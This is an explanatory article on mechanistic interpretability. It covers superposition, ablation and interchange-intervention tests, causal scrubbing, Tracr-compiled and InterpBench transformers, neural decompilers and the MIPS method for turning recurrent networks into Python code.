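# Mapping the weights of pruned and synthesised neural networks to readable modules

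## Weights, modules and what makes an explanation faithful

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Usually a training procedure sets them by adjusting each number until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. The resulting file contains millions or billions of decimals, with no labels to show which of them matter for closing a quotation and which for doing arithmetic.

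Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover a readable account of a network's computation from its weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled binary back into source code. One approach is to sort the weights into modules. A module is a set of weights that together do one job a person can state in words or code, such as "detects an open quote" or "counts brackets". Nobody has established that ordinary trained networks consist entirely of such modules, so researchers have often started with networks that are more likely to.

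A synthesised network gets its weights from a compiler or a second network, not from direct training on the task. If the compiler started from a known program, researchers can check a method's explanation against that program. Pruning means removing weights or units, either permanently or only to isolate the part that one task uses. A mask records what to keep as a list of on/off (or partial) switches, one for each weight, unit or component. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, note that a compiled transformer is a poor stand-in for a trained one because most of its weights and activations are zero and none of its concepts overlap. Pruning has a different problem, which is that the isolated part may behave differently than it did inside the full network.

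### From units to transformers

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias, which also counts as a weight), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Activations change with the network's input, but the weights stay the same. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input.

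Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all layers so far, with no processing of its own. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to copy information from one token's residual stream to another's. The match between a "query" vector at the receiving token and a "key" vector at each source token determines how much the head copies from that source, and a "value" vector holds the content. An MLP layer is a set of ordinary units that processes each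 token separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

### Why weights are hard to read

Different weights can define the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the outputs, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such orderings. ReLU units also allow rescaling. Since ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the function.

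The residual stream allows even more freedom, because rotating it, and adjusting all the matrices that touch it to match, doesn't change the network's behaviour. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe the general case in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If you apply an invertible transformation M to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow, you get a model that behaves identically but in which every coordinate is different. There is therefore no reason to expect the 40th number in a residual stream to mean anything. Units behind a ReLU are more likely to be meaningful, because the ReLU acts on each of them separately.

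Even so, one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units, so concepts share units. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a toy network that had to store five features (properties of the input) of unequal importance in two dimensions. When features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

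Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on the two far corners. A ReLU with a suitable negative bias can remove both errors as long as features seldom occur together. Large transformers seem likely to crowd features in this way. An MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model the units that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

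In late 2026, researchers began to dispute how severe the overlap is in real language models. That October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples of superposition. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in one open model have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Other measurements are consistent with his estimate. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are second networks trained to re-express activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report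 that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Not everyone accepts the broader conclusion. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

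Part of the disagreement may come from confusing whether each unit has one clear job with how many units a task needs. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse and predictable units of computation. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated their sparsity measurement on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even if individual neurons are legible, tracing a circuit would still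 involve a great many of them.

### A network with two hidden units

A very small case shows most of these difficulties at once. XOR, or "exclusive or", is the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. This network computes it:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
output = h1 − 2·h2
```

Both units have natural names. The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on, so h1 can be called a counter. The activation of h2 is above zero only when both inputs are on, so h2 can be called a "both" detector. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are on.

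Multiplying h2's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten gives h2 = ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10) and an output of h1 − 0.2·h2. The network still computes the same function, and the names still fit. But ranking the units' importance by weight size would now put h2 first by its incoming weights and last by its outgoing one.

Next, we switch h2 off in the original network, which researchers call ablation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a data set, which is 0.25 for h2 over the four inputs.

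| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | Output | Output, h2 at zero | Output, h2 at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

With h2 set to zero, the output is still correct on every input except (1, 1), the only one on which XOR and addition differ. If the test set omitted (1, 1), a researcher could delete h2, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the network adds its inputs. If (1, 1) made up one in a thousand test cases, that explanation would still score 99.9%. Mean ablation over all four inputs makes every output wrong by at least 0.5, so the choice of ablation can determine whether a unit appears unused.

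### Tests, from lenient to strict

Behavioural match is agreement between the outputs of an explanation and those of the network on a stated set of inputs. It is easy to check, and a single disagreement shows that an explanation is incomplete. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because different explanations can give the same outputs. For example, one account of the XOR network says that h1 holds the number of inputs that are on, h2 holds whether both are on, and the output is h1 − 2h2. Another says that h1 holds whether at least one input is on, h2 holds whether both are on, and the output is h1 − h2. Both accounts give the correct answer on all four inputs, so no behavioural test can separate them.

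The logical account lacks mechanistic faithfulness. A mechanistically faithful explanation describes the steps the network itself takes, as well as matching its outputs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) warn against "just-so" stories that have no connection to a model's internal workings. They also point out that a network's weights and activation functions already provide a complete causal description of it. The difficulty is finding a simpler description that is still true of the mechanism.

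Ablation tests intervene inside the network, usually to test a circuit, a subset of units and connections proposed to carry out one behaviour. The circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour with everything else ablated, and necessary if the behaviour fails without it. In the XOR network with h2 at zero, h1 is sufficient for three inputs. With h1 at zero, the output is right only on (0, 0), so h1 is necessary for the other three. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns requirements like these into formal statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised there, and whether the circuit is minimal. It applies the tests to six circuits from the literature.

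Ablation can locate a part, but it cannot establish what the part computes. If a backup exists elsewhere in the network, a part in constant use may also look unnecessary. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) raises a further objection to zero and mean ablation: both can put the network into states that it never reaches in normal use, with unpredictable effects on performance, and both remove variation that the rest of the network may rely on. The remedy it proposes is resampling ablation, which replaces an activation with the one that the same part produces on a different, randomly chosen input. (A harsher variant, adversarial ablation, searches for the partial ablation that does the most damage.)

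An interchange intervention tests what information a part of the network carries. The researcher runs the network on a base input, but replaces one internal value with the value it takes on a second input, the source, and uses the explanation to predict the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis that some location in it stores the sum of the first two. If the network runs on (1, 2, 3) but this location is given the value it takes on (4, 5, 6), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the paper's method, the researcher states a hypothesis as a small causal model, searches for an alignment between its variables and locations in the network, then runs the interventions.

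The test distinguishes the two accounts of XOR. When the base is (0, 1) and the value of h1 is swapped in from (1, 1), the network returns 2, as the counting account predicts, whereas the logical account predicts 1. Over all 16 pairs of base and source, the network's output after swapping h1 matches the counting account's prediction every time and the logical account's 10 times. The percentage of matches is called interchange intervention accuracy.

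Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every" and "not". A model built on BERT, an early transformer, scored 88% and partly realised the causal structure of a logical procedure for the task. A simpler network that scored 46% showed no such structure.

If the match holds for every pair of inputs and every variable in the explanation, the explanation is an exact abstraction of the network. In practice researchers test a sample, and *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy supports an account only on the pairs tested. Researchers also have to choose which alignments to try, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* says that the wrong choice can miss real structure.

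Gupta and colleagues found a more serious gap when they examined networks trained to pass interchange tests on the parts aligned with a known algorithm. Those parts can pass perfectly while other parts, which are never swapped, still affect the output. They correct this by also swapping values in the unaligned parts during training and penalising any resulting change in the output.

Causal scrubbing builds that demand into the test. The researcher writes down which parts of the network matter and what each one represents. The procedure then works backwards from the output and resamples everything that the explanation allows. Parts declared irrelevant get their activations from random inputs, while each part declared relevant gets its activation from another input that agrees on the property it supposedly represents. For example, a unit that is meant to check whether the first number exceeds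 3 may receive its value from any other input whose first number exceeds 3. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well with all these replacements made at once.

Suppose someone claims that, in the XOR network, h1 counts and h2 is irrelevant. If we replace h2 with its value on a randomly chosen one of the four inputs, the output is right 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% under zero ablation. But if the data set leaves out (1, 1), h2 is zero on every remaining input, so the replacement changes nothing and the false claim scores 100%.

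Redwood Research applied the procedure to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. It scored each account of the model on a scale from 0%, the loss (the error measure) with shuffled labels, to 100%, the loss of the intact model. Two partial accounts scored 88% and 84%. The full and most specific account scored 72%, which the team took as a sign that it was subtly wrong in several ways. In a two-layer language model, a first account of induction (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text) recovered 35%. After the team allowed information to flow along more paths, the figure rose to 86%.

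A false or incomplete explanation can still pass scrubbing. Scrubbing cannot distinguish two properties that always coincide in the data. It may also miss a circuit that suppresses a heuristic, because leaving the circuit out can make the heuristic look more effective than it is. An explanation that passes is also not necessarily the only one possible, and there are proofs that one network can have many explanations.

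### Finding a part, naming it and testing the name

Locating a part, naming it and testing that name are separate tasks, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at the others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a pruning algorithm found the few units that a small model needs to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The researchers then inspected the activations and called one unit a "quote detector". To test their descriptions, they altered activations by hand and watched the effect. They also checked whether units kept the same meaning over the whole training distribution, and found that only some did.

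Names based only on correlation are the least reliable. Researchers commonly use a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations, but Geiger and colleagues constructed a network in which a probe finds information that plays no part in producing the output. A name can also describe what activates a unit but miss the unit's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" both when the text asks who wrote one of the Gospels and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John.

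In the XOR network, h1 has activations of 0, 1 and 1 on the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), respectively. The names "counts the inputs that are on", "at least one is on" and "exactly one is on" all fit these values. Only the input (1, 1), where the activation is 2, rules out the last two.

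## Transformers compiled from a known program

The XOR network was easy to check because someone had chosen its weights to carry out a known rule. Compilers make the same kind of check possible for transformers. (Synthesis by a second network, called a hypernetwork, usually leaves no program to compare the result with.)

### RASP

A program for such a compiler may use only operations that a transformer can carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced a small language limited to such operations, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Every RASP variable holds one value for each token of the input. The built-in variables `tokens` and `indices` hold the tokens themselves and their positions. For the input "xacx", `tokens` is [x, a, c, x] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3].

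An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position without moving information between positions, roughly as an MLP layer does. Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together move information between positions and correspond to an attention head. `select` compares every pair of positions and produces a grid of ones and zeros, and `aggregate` uses each row of the grid to choose which values to average.

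Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, use a three-line program as their main example. At each position, it computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", counting the current one:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line is elementwise and gives [1, 0, 0, 1] for "xacx". The second marks, for each position (row), that position and all earlier ones:

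```
1 0 0 0
1 1 0 0
1 1 1 0
1 1 1 1
```

The third line averages `is_x` over the marked positions in each row, which gives [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2].

A RASP program also implies how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks for which they had written programs, and found that RASP helped predict how many layers and heads the trained models needed.

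### From code to weights

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, compiles RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer. It first builds a graph with one node for each operation and lists the values each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then converts each elementwise operation into a block of MLP units and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, where `select` determines where the head reads from and `aggregate` what it copies. Finally, it stacks these blocks and heads into layers and connects them through the residual stream.

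Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others and reserved for that variable in every layer. A categorical variable, such as a token's identity, gets one direction per possible value, with a 1 along the current value's direction and 0 along the rest (a one-hot encoding). A numerical variable gets a single direction, and the distance along it is the value. Tracr builds the network in an intermediate language, Craft, in which directions have names, so researchers can label each dimension of the finished model `tokens:x`, `is_x` and so on.

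The compiled model for the example program has 14 residual dimensions. Twelve encode the input, including one for a start-of-sequence marker and one that always holds 1. The other two are `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Attention and MLP layers alternate, starting with attention, so the model has four layers, and the first and last do nothing. The first MLP layer writes a 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x".

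The second attention layer performs the remaining steps. An attention head scores pairs of positions with a matrix that combines its query and key weights. Here that matrix is 14 by 14, and Tracr puts a 1 wherever the row stands for position i, the column stands for position j, and j ≤ i. Four positions need ten ones, arranged in the same triangle as the grid above. Tracr then adds ½ to the entry for the constant dimension and the start marker, and multiplies the whole matrix by 100.

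For the "c" in "xacx", the first three tokens each score 100, the start marker scores 50 and the final "x" scores 0. The softmax, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1, assigns a third of the attention to each of the first three tokens and less than 10⁻²² to the start marker. Another matrix copies the resulting average of `is_x` into `frac_prevs`. When a selector picks nothing, the start marker's 50 is the highest score, so the head reads from the marker by default.

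| Token | `is_x` | Where the head reads | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | x | 1 |
| a | 0 | x, a (1/2 each) | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | x, a, c (1/3 each) | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | all four (1/4 each) | 1/2 |

Some RASP programs need rewriting before Tracr can compile them, because RASP lets a programmer combine selectors with "and" and "or", and an attention head has no general equivalent. Adding the score matrices of two selectors works for "and", because a position that meets both conditions scores 2 and any other scores at most 1, so the softmax can separate them. The same sum fails for "or", because positions that meet both conditions outscore those that meet only one and, after the multiplication by 100, take nearly all the attention. Lindner and colleagues prove that no other attention matrix fixes this, except in special cases. The programmer can instead compute pairs of values first and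 select on those, but this requires many more dimensions. With such changes, Tracr could compile a program for every task in the original RASP paper.

### Compressing the compiled model

Trained networks presumably don't reserve a private direction for every variable. To see what happens when directions are scarce, Lindner and colleagues forced compiled models into a smaller residual stream. They put one matrix W between the stream and the layers, so that every layer's output passes through W into the smaller stream and the next layer reads it back through the transpose of W. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only W, to minimise

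```
output error + Σ over layers i of |h_i(x) − ĥ_i(x)|²
```

where h_i(x) is the output of layer i in the original model on input x, and ĥ_i(x) is the corresponding output in the compressed one. The second term penalises the compressed model for departing from the original at any layer, even if its final answers are right.

The example model was compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but got worse below that. Because every original direction had a name, the researchers could see what happened to each. In a version with 8 dimensions, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own dimensions. The directions for "a", "b" and "c", which the program never uses, disappeared. The position directions, only one of which is active at a time, overlapped, as the toy models of superposition would suggest. The directions for `tokens:x` and `is_x` also partly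 merged, which Lindner and colleagues attributed to the two variables carrying nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions with the most variation, did not distinguish in this way between variables the task needs and variables it doesn't.

A second program sorts numbers without duplicates. It counts how many tokens are less than or equal to each token, stores that count as a target position, and moves the token there. The compressed version was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point the same way. The difference came from the target position, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot category and the compressed model appears to store as a single number. The compiled model's labels therefore no longer accurately described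 the compressed model, even though the layers were frozen and the training penalised differences in layer outputs.

In *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Baker (2023) rebuilt the compression procedure and found it sensitive to the choice of penalty. When the residual stream was compressed to half its size and the penalty included only the layer-by-layer term, compressed models matched the original's outputs about 70% of the time on average, and some never matched them. Adding the output term raised the average to about 98%.

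### Reading the program back off the weights

A compiler lets researchers generate as many pairs of programs and weights as they like, then train a second network to recover the program from the weights. Baker notes that a fixed procedure could also invert Tracr, but it would only work on Tracr's own output. The hope is that a learned decompiler might also work on weights that no compiler produced.

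Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to recover RASP programs from the weights that Tracr compiles them into, using about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights. They generated programs at random by repeatedly picking a RASP function, filling its inputs from a pool of available variables, and adding its output to the pool. They discarded programs that Tracr could not compile correctly or quickly. The remaining programs had 5 to 12 lines, and their transformers had 8 to 42 weight matrices. The decompiler is modelled on OpenAI's speech-to-text model Whisper. It takes each weight matrix as one input token, along with the matrix's shape, role and place in the network, and produces the program piece by piece.

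Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs. When it was given the correct preceding part of the program at each step, it reproduced about 30% of programs exactly, 60% of its outputs ran, and 41% were functionally equivalent to the original, meaning they computed the same results. When it worked from its own previous output, as it would have to in practice, exact matches fell to 26%, but 91% of outputs ran and 73% were functionally equivalent. They suggest that these two rates rose because the decompiler could stay consistent with its own earlier choices.

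The gap between 26% and 73% is hard to interpret. Some of the inexact programs differ only trivially from the original. In one example, the original and the decompiled program apply different functions, the absolute value and "x if x > 0, else 0", to a variable that is never negative. Independent lines can also appear in either order. But functional equivalence only means that the outputs match, which is common even among random programs. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the data set, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% had identical code. In a project blog post, *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr considers whether many of the equivalent outputs were just programs that return nothing at every position, and reports that the decompiler also recovered more complex functions. The share of faithful decompilations probably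 lies between the two figures.

Baker's earlier decompiler did much worse on whole programs, but Baker tested it on three kinds of weights. "Standard" models came straight from Tracr. "Compressed" models had been through a version of the compression above. Baker trained the "natural" models from random weights to imitate a compiled model block by block.

| Weights | Programs in the data set | Tokens correct | Programs at least 90% correct | Programs fully correct |
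|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 900,000 | 73.04% | 13.27% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.38% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Natural | 71,000 | 60.18% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The set-up may explain part of the difference from Thurnherr and Riesen's exact-match rate. Baker's programs could be up to 15 lines long, and the decompiler predicted all the lines in one pass, so it could not use earlier lines to predict later ones. If it missed a line, every later line counted as wrong. The most common mistakes involved elementwise operations, because Tracr merges parallel ones into one MLP layer, where they are difficult to tell apart.

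The drop in accuracy from standard to natural weights suggests that natural weights are harder to decompile, but Baker also had far fewer examples of the harder kinds, and the decompilers overfitted. On natural weights, the decompiler reached 60% token accuracy. It got at least half the tokens right in 88.9% of these programs but every token right in none, so much of its success may come from general regularities of RASP code.

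Lauro Langosco, one of Baker's supervisors, has done related work. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* credits Langosco and colleagues with networks that generate RASP code from Tracr models and others that detect trojans, or backdoors, which are hidden flaws that let an attacker trigger a chosen mistake. In *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, Langosco, Alex and colleagues trained a detector on about 4,000 image classifiers, some with backdoors and some without, and report accuracy above 99%. Detecting a backdoor requires only a yes-or-no answer about a network, which is much easier than writing out its program.

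Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that their method is far from practical use. The decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Even a program of 5 to 12 lines can take minutes to understand, and Thurnherr compares going from weights to RASP with going from binary to assembly code. The method has worked only on compiled weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses a different method on normally trained transformers, pruning each one and rewriting it in a new dialect of RASP.

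### Ordinary-looking weights with a known circuit

The worked example supports the objection that compiled weights are mostly zero, since more than nine in ten entries of its 14-by-14 attention matrix are zero. Thurnherr's post describes lines and triangles in otherwise sparse compiled matrices, whereas trained matrices look almost random. A decompiler, or any other method, could do well on compiled weights by exploiting patterns that trained networks lack.

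Lindner and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar, and add that a useful method could conceivably fail on them because it relies on features that only real networks have. RASP is also limited. Its selectors are all-or-nothing, and it cannot express computations in which a language model makes one next token somewhat more likely than another. Compression helps a little, but Gupta and colleagues point out that components that were entirely zero before compression remain in the model afterwards.

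Their alternative, InterpBench, keeps the known algorithm and trains new weights to follow it. It has 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a Tracr program. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from an existing collection, TracrBench. The last transformer follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

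The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr's usually have one or two, so that some heads can be left out of the circuit. Gupta and colleagues assign each head in the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP layer to its counterpart. Strict interchange intervention training then draws pairs of inputs, a base and a source, and makes three adjustments to the weights for each pair:

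1. Perform the same interchange intervention on a component of the compiled model and on the matching component of the new one, and adjust the new model's weights to bring the two outputs closer.
2. Perform an interchange intervention on a component of the new model that has no counterpart in the circuit. The output should still be the correct answer for the base input, so penalise any error.
3. Run the new model on the base input without interference, and penalise any error.

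The second adjustment makes the training strict. Suppose a network is meant to compute 3x + 2. The aligned component does so correctly, but two unaligned components add x and −x to the output. Their contributions cancel, so the output is always correct and the network passes every interchange test on the aligned component. However, swapping the value of just one unaligned component changes the output.

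Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the expected result every time on held-out data. They then measured how often swapping a single component changed the output. In 12 of the models, components outside the circuit had no measurable effect. In the other four, the largest effect was 9%, in the model for the fraction-of-x program. Without the strict penalty, components outside the circuit often had large effects.

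Mean ablation of single components agreed with the swaps, but zero ablation did not. In one model, setting a typical component outside the circuit to zero changed 75% of outputs. One reason may be that the strict penalty allows an unaligned component to add a constant to the output, which zero ablation removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the result may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though they also note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

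Ablating everything outside the circuit at once changed the outputs even more. In the fraction-of-x model, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, only 28.9% of outputs stayed within 0.1 of their original values, and 84.1% stayed within 0.25. The known circuit is therefore not sufficient on its own, but this does not refute it, because unnatural internal states may account for part of the change.

To check how realistic their InterpBench models were, Gupta and colleagues compared them with transformers trained on the same tasks in the usual way. For the fraction-of-x task, the weights of one MLP matrix were distributed very similarly in both, but quite differently in the Tracr model. They also ran an automatic circuit finder on all three kinds of model, ablated the parts it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy at different settings. Across 11 tasks, the InterpBench results were closer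 than the Tracr results to those of the ordinary models. These checks are reasonable but indirect, because networks with similar weight distributions can organise their computation differently. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, which leaves too few concepts for superposition to appear.

### Which circuit finders recovered the truth

With the true circuits in hand, Gupta and colleagues could grade methods that search for circuits automatically. They scored each method by how well it ranked true connections above false ones. The five methods follow three approaches:

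- ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output and tests connections by intervening on them, dropping those that make little difference.
- Subnetwork probing learns a mask over components by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping too many. An edgewise version learns a mask over connections.
- Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all connections at once from gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each internal value. A variant with integrated gradients smooths the estimate by averaging over several points.

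Only ACDC measures effects directly, and the rest rely on gradients. ACDC performed better than both versions of subnetwork probing and better than plain edge attribution patching, which did poorly. The integrated-gradients variant of edge attribution patching was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC's advantage over subnetwork probing was clear (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier tests, which relied largely on circuits worked out by hand, had found the two about equal.

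Some of this ranking may come from the way the models were made. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap test passed, and they suggest that this could explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly. If so, those methods might do better on ordinary networks. On one task, however, every method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC, and the researchers did not investigate why.

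The case for having known circuits at all is stronger. Gupta and colleagues also tested the hand-derived circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Earlier comparisons had used this circuit as an answer key, but some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP layer, which the circuit leaves out, changed the answer 99.9% of the time, so those comparisons would have given a lower score to a method that correctly reported the layer as important.

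*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks run the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and compare the result with the full list, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each program, they used Gupta and colleagues' training method to produce 100 transformers with different weights and architectures, all at least 96% accurate.

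Their test compares internal activations. If two networks run the same algorithm, neither should resemble variants of itself more closely than it resembles the other. A score of 0 means the activations always distinguish the two networks, and a score of 1 means they never do. Networks from the same program scored high. Networks from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and a sorting network paired with a counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were. This calibration assumes that the trained variants follow their programs, which the ablation results above leave somewhat uncertain. Sun and Toneva also apply the score to GPT-2 and to Pythia, another family of language models, where it can be checked only against circuits that other researchers have proposed.

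## Recurrent networks turned into Python code

For a compiled transformer, the program comes first and the weights second. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, reverse the order: they train a network on examples of a task and then extract a Python program from it automatically. Their method, MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory, a vector called the hidden state. At each step a small network, f, combines the previous hidden state with the next input, and a second one, g, turns the new hidden state into an output:

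```
h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i)
y_i = g(h_i)
```

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so it is structured like a program with a loop. The hidden state holds the variables, and f updates them. MIPS is designed to identify these variables and write f and g as short formulas.

### A small network in tidy coordinates

MIPS begins by looking for the smallest network that can learn the task. It ranks about 75 million network sizes from smallest to largest, first by depth, then by hidden-state size, then by layer width. At each size it tries, it trains five networks from different random weights. It moves up the ranking until one gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 examples, then searches back down for the smallest size that still succeeds. The size it finds often fits the task. For example, a network that repeats the number from k steps earlier has to hold the current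 number and the k before it, and the search found k + 1 hidden dimensions.

Even the weights of a minimal network look random, because the coordinates of its hidden state are arbitrary, like those of a residual stream. If f is linear, with h_i = W·h_{i−1} + V·x_i + b, then for any invertible matrix A, replacing W with AWA⁻¹, V with AV and b with Ab gives an equivalent network, provided g's first matrix is also multiplied on the right by A⁻¹.

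MIPS uses this freedom to choose convenient coordinates, in five steps called normalisers. The first evens out the spread of the hidden states, only to make the next step more stable. The second puts W into Jordan normal form, which is as close to diagonal as a change of coordinates can make it, so that the hidden numbers interact as little as possible. The third simplifies how the input enters the hidden state, and the fourth moves constants that have no effect on later steps out of f and into g. The last rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number, and is the only step meant to change the function.

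Normalisers can greatly change the final code. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, MIPS without normalisers printed a correct program with updates such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With normalisers, it printed a program that stores the last five inputs in `a` to `e`, shifts them by one place at each step, and outputs `a+b+c+d+e`.

### From hidden states to whole numbers

The next step replaces the continuous hidden state with a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a rule for which state follows each input. Michaud and colleagues found that networks trained on whole numbers tend to place their hidden states on a grid, usually slanted and stretched, with some points missing. Their integer autoencoder recovers the grid by writing each hidden state as h = A·k + b, where k is a list of whole numbers.

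In one dimension this is easy to do by hand. If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5, so the states are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2. The network never reached the state for 3. In more dimensions, MIPS applies the same greatest-common-divisor idea to the volumes of grid cells. Real hidden states are noisy, so it accepts small remainders and selects the grid that gives the shortest description of the data. The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), reports the same results for any error threshold between 0.01 and 0.1.

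When f is linear, MIPS can read the grid directly from the weights. An input changes the hidden state by V at once and by W·V one step later. In a network that adds the last two numbers, these two effects are large and all later ones are close to zero, so the hidden state must hold two whole numbers. The program that MIPS printed for this task has two updates, and outputs `a`:

```
next_a = -b + x + 99
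next_b = -x + 99
```

The variable `b` holds 99 - p, where p is the previous input, so the first line becomes p + x, the sum of the last two numbers. The sign and the 99 come from the labelling of the grid, which can start anywhere and run in either direction.

Hidden states that encode bits form clusters, with four clusters for two bits and eight for three. MIPS tries every way of labelling the clusters with bits and keeps the labelling that gives the shortest program.

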